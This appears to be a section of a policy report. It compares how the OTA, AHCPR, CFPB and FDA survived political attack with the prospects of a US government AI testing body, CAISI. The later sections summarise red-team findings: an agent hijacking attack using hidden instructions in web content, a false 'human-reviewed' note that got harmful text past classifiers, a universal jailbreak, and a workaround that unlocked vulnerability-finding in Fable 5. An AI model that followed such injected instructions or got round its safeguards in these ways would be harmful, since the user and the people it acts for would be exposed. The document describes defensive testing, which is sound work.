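Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. As part of the legislative branch, the office was exempt from White House budget review, which puts it in the safest row of the table. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election, they ended its funding of a little over $20 million a year, and it closed in 1995, after 23 years. Republican leaders presented the closure as a saving in Congress's own budget. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. The Democratic majority had tolerated that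 expansion.

The OTA had admirers in both parties, and the Republican congressman Amo Houghton fought to save it. But its main users were the members and committees of Congress, and the election changed who those were. Companies and universities read its reports but didn't pay for them or build anything that depended on new ones. The OTA was exempt from the president's budget process, but that didn't protect it from Congress. Its founding law still stands, so Congress could revive the office by funding it, but in three decades no group has pressed hard enough to make that happen. Of the three agencies, the OTA is the most similar to a testing body that only measures and publishes, and it had the longest time to find defenders.

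The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research was much younger when it faced abolition. Congress created it in 1989 to study which medical treatments work and to sponsor guidelines for doctors. In December 1994 it published a guideline on acute low back pain, which found that surgery helped few patients in the early months. Researchers it funded had also questioned the evidence for spinal fusion, a common and lucrative operation. Back surgeons organised against the agency, and one of them founded a lobbying group that urged Congress to abolish it. The new Republican majority was looking for programs to cut, and in 1995 the House voted to end the agency's funding.

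By then the agency had existed for less than six years, but it had defenders. Much of its budget went to grants, so university health researchers across the country stood to lose income, and their institutions had lobbyists. Several medical and hospital associations also defended it. Congress cut its budget by more than a fifth but did not abolish it. In 1996 the agency stopped writing guidelines and began reviewing evidence that other organisations could use to write their own. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping "policy" from its name.

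The agency's allies saved the research grants, which they valued most. Its guidelines, which had angered a powerful profession, had the weakest defence because other bodies could write them. The equivalent for a testing body would be to keep its research program but stop naming models that failed. The rescue was also not permanent, as the health department announced in March 2025 that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy.

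The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had stronger formal protection than either of the others. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, so it did not depend on a yearly appropriation. It could write binding rules and enforce them, and its director served a five-year term. By Lewis's estimates, a regulator with a statute, a fixed term for its head and a separate budget would have about a 98% chance of lasting 15 years, and the bureau has lasted that long.

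The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau faced opposition before it opened, but it later gained some unexpected allies. In May 2011, two months before the opening, 44 Republican senators pledged to block any director unless Congress weakened the bureau's structure. A mortgage rule that took effect in 2014 protected lenders from liability on certain lower-risk loans that met its standards, and lenders rebuilt their software and checks around it. When a case that threatened the bureau's funding reached the Supreme Court in 2023, the Mortgage Bankers Association and other housing groups warned that throwing out the bureau's rules could disrupt the housing market. The court upheld the funding in May 2024.

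That support did not extend to the rest of the bureau's work. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered staff to stop nearly all work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money. The bureau dropped many of its enforcement cases, and in April it tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. That July Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half. The staff union and consumer groups, rather than the mortgage lenders, led the resistance by suing. The lenders wanted stable rules, which they could have without an active enforcer.

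The courts have kept the bureau in existence without restoring its work. In late March 2025 a federal judge ordered the administration not to dismantle the bureau, and on 18 April she halted that month's dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August, but the full appeals court set that decision aside in December and agreed to rehear the case. The administration also argued that the Federal Reserve had been losing money and so had no earnings to fund the bureau. The judge rejected this, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. The bureau then still had its founding law and a source of money, but it was run by an official who had tried to shut most of it down. The statute had preserved the bureau, as the survival estimates would predict, but had protected much less of its function.

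### Investment, enemies and the electoral calendar

The three agencies differed in how much other people had come to depend on them, and in whether those people depended on the part under attack. Age explains little about how the agencies fared, since the oldest was the only one to close.

People came to depend on an agency fastest when it gave them something they could not easily get elsewhere. Health researchers had a stake as soon as they received their first grants. Mortgage lenders gained theirs when the safe harbor took effect, about three and a half years after the law that created the bureau, and within 13 years of that law they had defended the bureau at the Supreme Court. Patashnik found that investments of this sort helped airline deregulation survive. The OTA gave its readers advice, which they could use once and set aside, and it did not gain a comparable group of defenders in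 23 years.

Opponents can organize much faster than defenders. The back surgeons did so within a few months of one unwelcome guideline, and the financial industry's allies in the Senate opposed the consumer bureau before it had done anything. An agency can delay opposition by avoiding offense, but a testing body that never publishes a bad result has little to offer the buyers and insurers who might defend it. A testing body would do better to have some users before its first damaging report, although it cannot always choose when a developer will release a dangerous model.

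How soon an agency faces a hostile government depends mostly on the election calendar. In Lewis's data, agencies spent about 46% of their years under a president of a different party from the one in office when they were created. An agency may have eight years before that happens if it is founded early in a president's first term, but very little time if it is founded late in a term. The US center had about 14 months between its announcement and the inauguration of a president from the other party, less than half the time it took the consumer bureau to give mortgage lenders a reason to care whether it survived.

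If companies need four years to build a testing body's results into their products and contracts, the survival estimates imply that a body created by executive action has about a 74% chance of still existing when they finish. The chance falls to 55% if they need eight. These rough figures average over friendly and hostile governments, so the odds are probably worse for a body that faces a change of party in its second year.

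## How drug companies came to want FDA approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, and a refusal can cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Drug companies nevertheless pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, and they lobby Congress to keep the arrangement. This support took most of the twentieth century to develop, far longer than a new AI testing body is likely to have before a hostile government takes office.

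### Two disasters and the power to refuse

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require companies to show the government anything before selling a drug. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how hard this made enforcement. Officials seized a worthless cancer remedy in 1910, but the Supreme Court then ruled that the law did not cover false claims that a medicine worked. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the government could prove intent to defraud. Officials later prosecuted the seller of Banbar, a horsetail extract promoted for diabetes, and showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with the seller. The law did little for honest manufacturers, who had no official way to show that their drugs were any better than Banbar.

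A bill to replace the law reached the Senate in 1933 but, according to the FDA's *Part II*, stalled in Congress for five years. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 107 people, many of them children. Officials could seize it only because its name was misleading, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none.

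Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. Companies now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. But the FDA's power to refuse was still weak. According to an FDA history of the later reforms, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. A drug could therefore reach the market because a reviewer was too slow or overworked to act in time.

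This 60-day limit mattered for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in West Germany. In 1960 an American company applied to sell it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, found the safety evidence inadequate and had to keep renewing her objection so that the 60 days would not run out. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it had harmed thousands of babies in Western Europe. The FDA counts 17 such births in the United States, where the company had given doctors the drug for trials.

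Senator Estes Kefauver had spent several years investigating drug prices, but his bill lacked the votes to pass until the thalidomide disaster revived it. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. The revised bill passed both chambers unanimously in October 1962. It required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it.

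The companies did not welcome the 1962 law, which also required the FDA to check whether drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone worked. Over about two decades, the agency examined more than 3,400 products and found over 1,000 of them ineffective. Upjohn sued to keep one of these, the combination antibiotic Panalba, on the market and lost in 1970. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the flow of new drugs without improving their quality much.

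### Why a credible refusal makes approval valuable

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that the FDA's reputation has been the main source of its power and also a limit on it. In this account, a reputation is a set of beliefs about what an agency can do and whom it serves, and those beliefs vary by audience. Doctors and scientists judge the agency's evidence, companies and courts watch how it reaches decisions, and members of Congress hear from all of them. The general public has little technical knowledge, but many people believe that the agency "has kept them safe", as Carpenter put it in the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010).

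Carpenter distinguishes four kinds of reputation:

| Kind of reputation | What an audience asks | An example from drug review |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | Does the agency achieve what it is there to do? | Unsafe drugs stay off the market |
| Technical | Does it have the necessary expertise? | Reviewers can find a flaw in a company's trial |
| Procedural | Does it follow fair and lawful rules? | Rival companies face the same standard of evidence |
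| Moral | Does it protect the people who depend on it? | Reviewers resist a company's pressure |

Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide helped the FDA on most of these counts. But a strong reputation for caution can make an agency slow. Patients harmed by a drug the FDA approved are easy to identify, while those who die waiting for a good drug are usually not, and withdrawing an approval is embarrassing and difficult. A reviewer who wants to protect the agency's reputation therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence. AIDS activists, who saw this delay as a failure by the agency, protested at its headquarters in 1988.

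Approval is worth more to a company when the agency rejects more of the bad drugs. Suppose companies submit 100 drugs, of which 50 work. If the agency approves them all, a doctor who prescribes an approved drug has a 50% chance of choosing one that works, the same as with no agency. If it approves 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, 45 good drugs and 5 bad ones reach the market, and the chance rises to 90%. If political pressure then leads it to approve half of the bad drugs, the chance falls to 45 in 70, or about 64%.

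Companies with approved drugs are worse off when the FDA becomes lenient with other companies, because doctors then have less reason to trust FDA approval. Each company would still like leniency for its own next drug. Established companies also have trial departments and experienced regulatory staff that a new competitor would have to build or hire, so the cost of meeting the standard partly protects them from competition.

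Investors also benefit from predictable standards. An analyst quoted in Jensen's (2026) *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* thought a clearer framework for rare disease drugs might make estimating their chances of approval less of a "guessing game". The FDA's own *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone* credits regulation with raising consumer confidence, putting competitors on an equal footing and reducing the threat of litigation.

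A simpler explanation is that companies want approval because selling a drug without it is illegal. They would want it even from an agency nobody trusted. Dietary supplements offer a partial test. Their manufacturers could have accepted drug-style review for whatever prestige it brought, but they campaigned against stricter FDA control, and in 1994 Congress let them sell most supplements without proving that the products worked. The FDA's reputation makes approval more valuable, but it probably would not have led many drug companies to seek approval voluntarily. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praised the historical scholarship but found the book less useful for understanding what motivates regulators.

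### The bargain of 1992

By the 1980s, drug companies' main complaint about the FDA was delay. They had opposed earlier proposals for user fees, which regulated firms pay to fund the agency that reviews their products, partly because the money might have replaced taxpayers' funding. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) addressed this objection by reserving the fees for drug review and requiring Congress to keep up its own contribution. In return, the FDA promised to approve or refuse applications by set deadlines. By 2002, its target for a standard application was ten months.

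A company pays a fee when it submits a drug application and a yearly fee for each eligible approved product. For fiscal 2027, RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data, half that for one without, and $416,857 a year per product. These fees are small for a successful drug. One with sales of $1 billion a year brings in the full application fee in less than two days, so its maker would gladly pay far more to reach the market a month earlier.

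The yearly charges are designed to raise 80% of the revenue, so companies with many products on the market pay most of the total. Small companies can get a waiver for their first application, and many drugs for rare diseases are exempt. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, companies paid no fee on about 43% of that year's applications, weighted by the fee each would otherwise have owed. The fees go into a common pool rather than paying for particular reviews.

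Three legal conditions connect the fees to taxpayers' money:

- Congress must give the FDA at least as much for salaries and expenses as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation and leaving fees aside.
- The yearly appropriation must specify how much the agency may collect in fees.
- The FDA must spend a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review, based on what it spent in 1997.

If Congress appropriates too little, the FDA also loses the fees that drug companies pay, so the companies have a reason to defend its public funding. But this protection has become weak. In fiscal 2025 the minimum appropriation was $1.59 billion and the FDA received $3.52 billion, so Congress could have cut the appropriation by more than half without going below the minimum. The separate minimum for drug review spending was $288 million and actual spending was $399 million, so that could have been cut by 28%.

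Drug companies fund a much larger share of the FDA's drug review than they did in the 1990s. Fees covered 7% of the program's costs in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), and 77% in fiscal 2025, according to the FDA. Across the whole agency, including food and tobacco, fees provide $3.64 billion of the $7.07 billion budget for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The same report shows that fee revenue has risen by about 32% since 2021, while taxpayer funding has risen by about 4%.

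The law expires every five years, so the companies have to return to Congress to keep the system going. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry negotiate new performance goals. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally accepted their terms unchanged and that many in Washington regard the renewal as "must pass" legislation. For that reason, members of Congress often attach other FDA measures to it.

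The current law runs out in September 2027. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, reports that the FDA and industry held 127 negotiating sessions on its replacement. The FDA consulted patient and consumer groups separately. It describes the seventh consultation, in May, as a half-hour meeting to confirm that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA, 2026). At the sixth, consumer groups had raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data.

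Industry also used its role in the negotiations to change an administration proposal. The FDA had suggested a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug on humans abroad. By April 2026, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), the negotiators were moving towards a $2 million fee reduction for companies that ran their first human trials in the United States.

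### Faster reviews and the dispute over safety

Reviews became much faster after 1992. A review article for emergency physicians, *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, puts the median approval time at 29 months in 1987 and 17 months within two years of the fee law. The share of reviewed drugs that eventually won approval also rose, from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. According to Meadows, the fees let the FDA increase its staff for reviewing new drugs by 60%. The larger staff could explain the faster reviews.

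The FDA was under pressure from AIDS activists and had begun to create faster routes to approval before companies paid the first fees, so comparing approval times before and after the fees can't show how much the fees sped up approval. The economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues tried to account for the existing trend and still found that the fee laws had substantially reduced approval times.

The evidence on safety is less settled. Berndt's group found no statistically significant change in the proportion of new drugs that companies later withdrew over safety problems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2002 that withdrawals had risen only slightly, from 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before 1993 to 3.5% in the eight years after. But withdrawals are rare, so even a worrying increase could be hard to detect. Withdrawal rates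 also don't count drugs that stay on the market with serious new warnings. The economist Mary Olson found more reports of serious adverse reactions for drugs that were reviewed faster.

Review deadlines may cause more trouble than speed itself. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. In a 2012 analysis, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more withdrawals and severe warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications might take longer and also carry more risk, which would explain part of the pattern. Still, deadlines put a kind of pressure on reviewers with unanswered questions that did not exist before 1992, and companies now negotiate those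 deadlines.

### What the companies defended

After the Republicans won the 1994 elections, Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, called the FDA the country's leading job killer. A think tank close to Gingrich proposed letting private organisations take over most drug reviews. The large drug companies generally wanted only a faster agency that demanded less. Their trade association lobbied for tighter deadlines, more outside review and greater freedom to tell doctors about unapproved uses of approved drugs, but it did not campaign to abolish federal approval.

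Bills with many of these changes failed in 1996. The fee law was due to expire a year later, and Congress renewed it as part of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act. The act supported accelerated approval and gave companies six extra months of market exclusivity for drugs they studied in children. It also let the FDA rely on a single strong trial with supporting evidence in some cases. The agency kept its veto, but industry deserves only part of the credit, since President Clinton could have blocked a more radical bill and many Democrats opposed one. The fees gave companies a reason to keep the FDA in business, but because Congress had to renew them, companies also had a chance to change how the agency worked.

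The staff cuts of 2025 were a harder test. In February the Trump administration dismissed several hundred recently hired FDA employees, including reviewers of medical devices, whose makers also pay user fees. The device makers' trade association objected, and within about a week the agency asked many of the reviewers to return. The medical article *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that the agency cut about 3,500 positions in April, more than one in six. The health department said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors. The office that answered questions about drug safety from doctors and the public lost 75% to 90% of its staff.

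More than 200 biotechnology executives, investors and patient advocates wrote to the chair of the Senate health committee that month to warn about the damage. Many small biotechnology companies have no product to sell until the FDA approves their first one, so they can run out of money if approval is delayed. The largest companies were more guarded in public. They faced threats of tariffs and pressure to lower prices, so a fight with the administration could have cost them far more than lobbying fees.

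Companies and their trade groups helped defend the FDA's public funding through the Alliance for a Stronger FDA, a coalition with patient and consumer organisations. A draft budget from April 2025 would have cut that funding by about 18.6%, MedTech Dive reported. The formal budget request was for an 11.4% cut, with a 4% increase in user fees, according to the FDA. Congress cut the funding by about 4%, and a third of that cut came from the expiry of a temporary innovation fund.

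Medtech Insight's *Trump's Preliminary 2026 HHS Budget Plan Protects US FDA User Fee Collection* found that even the draft budget would have left the fees intact. But the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*, citing agency sources, reported that under a House funding bill the FDA might have to cut programs that fees did not support to meet its minimum spending on reviews. A rule that gives companies a stake in public funding can therefore push the remaining funding towards the work they care about most.

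The fees did not protect the agency's staff very well either. Staff time spent on drug review rose by 3% in fiscal 2025, but the April layoffs came halfway through that year. The agency was not short of fee money, since it finished the year with $414 million in unspent drug fees, up from $297 million. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies and drug developers were finding it harder to deal with. It also had no permanent commissioner, and some analysts expected this to last for the rest of Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

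Industry spoke most clearly when the fee agreement was at stake. After the FDA published the proposed terms in August 2026, the head of PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, urged Congress to "move swiftly" to renew the law, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter*. BIO, the biotechnology trade group, praised the agreement's commitments on core reviews and predictable performance. Companies also lobbied for public funding, and some openly objected to the layoffs. But they supported the part of the FDA that decides on their products more strongly than the offices that warn the public about those products.

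### What carries over to AI testing

Parts of this history could repeat with an AI testing body. A developer might value a good result from a tester that customers trusted, and it would have a reason to oppose lower standards for its competitors. Developers might also pay for faster or better testing, although fees would increase the risk of capture. If the law had to be renewed every five years, developers who wanted the body to continue would have a regular reason to defend it.

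The largest difference is that the FDA can veto a product, a power AI developers have strong reasons to resist giving a testing body. A drug company loses sales every day it waits for the FDA, so it will pay for more reviewers. A developer in a voluntary program can release its model before the testers finish, so a shortage of testers does it little harm. Without a veto, a testing body can still make a good result valuable by publishing bad ones. The US center largely lost this option when officials halted its public reports.

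The FDA also has a settled method, the controlled trial, in which researchers give one group of patients the drug and another a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the results. Companies know years in advance what kind of evidence they need and can build departments to produce it. AI testers are still working out how to tell whether a model has solved a task or found a shortcut, and a test can become too easy within a year. A company that invested heavily in passing this year's tests might have to start again for the next model.

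Drugs also stay on the market much longer than AI models. A medicine can earn money for a decade or more after approval, which makes a ten-month review tolerable and a yearly product fee worth paying. Leading developers replace their models within months, so a ten-month review could end after the model has already been replaced.

The time it took may be the hardest part of the FDA's experience to copy. After the 1906 law, Congress took 32 years to give the agency a weak power to refuse drugs, 56 years to give it a full veto and 86 years to give it industry fees. For the first 30 years of the veto, the FDA had to rely mainly on its founding laws, the public memory of two disasters and its standing among doctors and scientists, while many of the companies that now fund it fought its decisions.

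## What AI developers gain from government testing

Testing is voluntary, but five leading American developers have agreed to let the US center examine their models, and one of them, OpenAI, has asked Congress to make testing compulsory. Developers gain several things from testing, and a company that would fight to keep one may not care much about the others.

### A voluntary test, from agreement to safety report

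A round of testing starts with a memorandum. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024. *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) noted that pressure for regulation was growing at the time and that California was considering a controversial AI bill. The memoranda are not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024), so a company gives up little by signing one.

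The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026 allow testing in classified facilities and let staff from other agencies take part. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

The developer then decides how much to show the testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave them, including models with no safeguards, design documents and the rules on which requests to refuse. Testers could also see live scores from its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for harmful content. The scores showed how close each failed attack had come to working.

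OpenAI went further in some respects with UK AISI. It let the institute read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). These advantages, which real attackers don't have, let the testers find weaknesses quickly, but some of those weaknesses would have been very hard for an outsider to exploit.

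CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf, shows what government testers can add. In 2025, CAISI found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions in material the agent reads take over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

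Government testers got harmful text past Anthropic's early classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also built a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards, since blocking that one technique would have left similar ones open.

Government testers report their findings to developers privately, often many times in one project. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI and UK AISI staff met roughly once a week, and the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round, and the testers attacked them again.

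The public usually learns about government testing from the developer. In the system card, or safety report, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it had run most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers' findings contributed to its risk assessments and its decision to launch. Anthropic also names CAISI and UK AISI in *Voluntary commitments*, a public list of its safety practices.

The companies chose which findings to publish, so these accounts probably leave out tests that were slow or found little. But CAISI relies on the accounts too. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the two companies' posts for evidence of what CAISI had achieved.

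Developers still decide whether to give government testers access to their models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without pre-release testing by UK AISI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### What a good result is worth

Customers and legislators have limited trust in a developer's own assurance that its model is safe. Passing a government test can make that assurance more credible but, as with FDA approval, how much more depends on how hard the test is to pass.

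Suppose customers think a new model has an 80% chance of being safe, and that 95% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones pass the test. Of 100 such models, 80 are safe and 76 of those pass. The other 20 are unsafe, and 8 of those pass. A customer who sees a pass should therefore conclude that

P(safe | pass) = (0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.84 ≈ 90%

If every model passed, a pass would leave the customer's belief at 80%.

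| Test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything passes | 100% | 100% | 80% | No failures |
| Moderate | 95% | 40% | 90% | 25% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 97% | 18% |

Raising a buyer's confidence in a model from 80% to 90% can decide a sale. A hospital that wants at least 85% confidence would not buy any of these models untested, or after a test that every model passes. With the moderate test, it would be willing to buy any of the 84 in 100 that pass.

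Developers as a group therefore gain from a test that a model can fail, although each would like its own model to pass. A company confident in its safeguards has the most to gain, since a safe model has a 95% chance of passing and an unsafe one has only a 40% chance. Testing cannot improve every developer's standing, because the average belief that a model is safe, taken across passes and failures, is still 80%.

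A developer gains even more if it can publish a pass and keep a failure private. Suppose half of 100 developers take the moderate test, customers do not know which ones, and only those that pass announce it. Customers then see no result from 58 developers, the 50 that skipped the test and the 8 that failed it. Of those 58 models, 42 are safe, so customers give a model with no published result about a 72% chance of being safe. They would give a model that failed only a 25% chance if the tester published the result, so a developer that failed is far better off keeping it private. The developers that skipped the test lose a little, because customers cannot distinguish them from those that failed.

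The US center doesn't award a pass, but developers can present its involvement as close to one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the government's standard testing process and that the government had asked for no changes, according to *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. That is reassuring only if the government asks for changes when it finds a problem, and outsiders have little way of knowing how often it does. The same commentary doubted that the testers understood what they were dealing with.

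### Weapons expertise, one contact and state laws

Governments have knowledge about weapons that a developer cannot easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. A private testing firm would struggle to offer the same help because much of this knowledge is secret.

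In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic already pays outside researchers to report flaws and uses private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. If the US center, CAISI, closed, the company would lose only its help in finding flaws that these others would miss. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent suggests that this loss can be substantial, but it is probably smaller than the loss of help with nuclear or biological weapons. Even for those weapons, a developer needs the government's experts more than the center itself, and the nuclear project shows that it can sometimes work directly with another agency.

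As industry's main contact in government, the center was also supposed to spare developers from dealing with many agencies. Under CAISI it brought together experts from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce. In theory, a company could negotiate access once and let the center share the findings. This benefit had shrunk by the end of June 2026, when Anthropic was dealing with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several national security agencies.

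Federal testing also gives developers an argument against differing state laws. If a well-equipped federal body already tests the most capable models, a state has less reason to run its own tests. In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that states should not have to manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, since federal experts have the skills and the access to classified systems.

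Once a federal system exists, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same risks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought such a bargain might be acceptable but feared that Congress would weaken the federal rules or that an administration would not enforce them. Either outcome could leave the country with less protection than the state laws had provided.

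The bargain also affects whether the center survives. Developers have a reason to support the center while they are trying to persuade Congress to override state laws. Once Congress has done so, that reason disappears unless the federal law makes the override depend on the testing.

### The export controls of June 2026

A developer might also hope testing will protect it from sudden government action. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests that testing can help end a dispute but may not prevent one.

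Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work and released Fable to the public with extra safeguards to block those abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

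Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off all users.

The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the order might make investors doubt whether the company could stay at the cutting edge if the government kept singling out its models.

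Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was and who had behaved badly. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that officials believed that the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had only asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and reported that all of them could produce the exploit.

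Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

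Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He used the word "approve", as a licensing agency would, although the program was still voluntary.

CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, and neither its agreement with Anthropic nor the government's pre-launch testing prevented them. If CAISI's researchers thought the original safeguards were strong, their technical judgement does not explain the controls. Politics may have played a part. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported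 that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only company at risk.

Protection from such orders could be worth a lot. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forced withdrawal would cost a developer $500 million and that an agreed testing process would cut the yearly chance of one from 10% to 6%. The process would be worth $20 million a year to that company alone, twice the center's budget. But the chance falls only if the officials who can halt a release accept the center's findings. If they prefer the National Security Agency's advice, the developer would benefit from good relations with that agency instead.

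Anthropic's response fits this reasoning. It offered "designated government partners" earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their tests. Those partners could include CAISI, but the offer did not depend on CAISI continuing to exist. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cited the planned share sale as one reason for the company to try to end its conflict with the administration.

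### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of the testing body it wants. On June 2, 2026, ten days before the export controls, it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law. In it, OpenAI asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive salaries. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release.

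CAISI could recommend changes under this plan but could not block a release. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it responded. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using advanced models that had not been evaluated.

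Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who works on AI policy, called the plan reasonable in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Ball thought a civilian agency working mostly with unclassified material was less likely to turn testing into licensing. Mowshowitz agreed that evaluations with a deadline and no veto would help the leading developers, but he doubted the lack of a formal veto would matter much if a test revealed something alarming enough, because the government would probably act anyway.

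The deadline gives developers less reason to defend the center's budget. Unlike a drug company waiting for the FDA, a developer would not lose sales if the center had too few testers. It would lose only the benefits of the test itself, such as expert advice and a result it could show to customers.

Even so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent part of that June in Washington urging members of Congress to fund more testing at the Commerce Department and to add experts in cybersecurity and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he also urged them to reject any requirement for federal approval before release.

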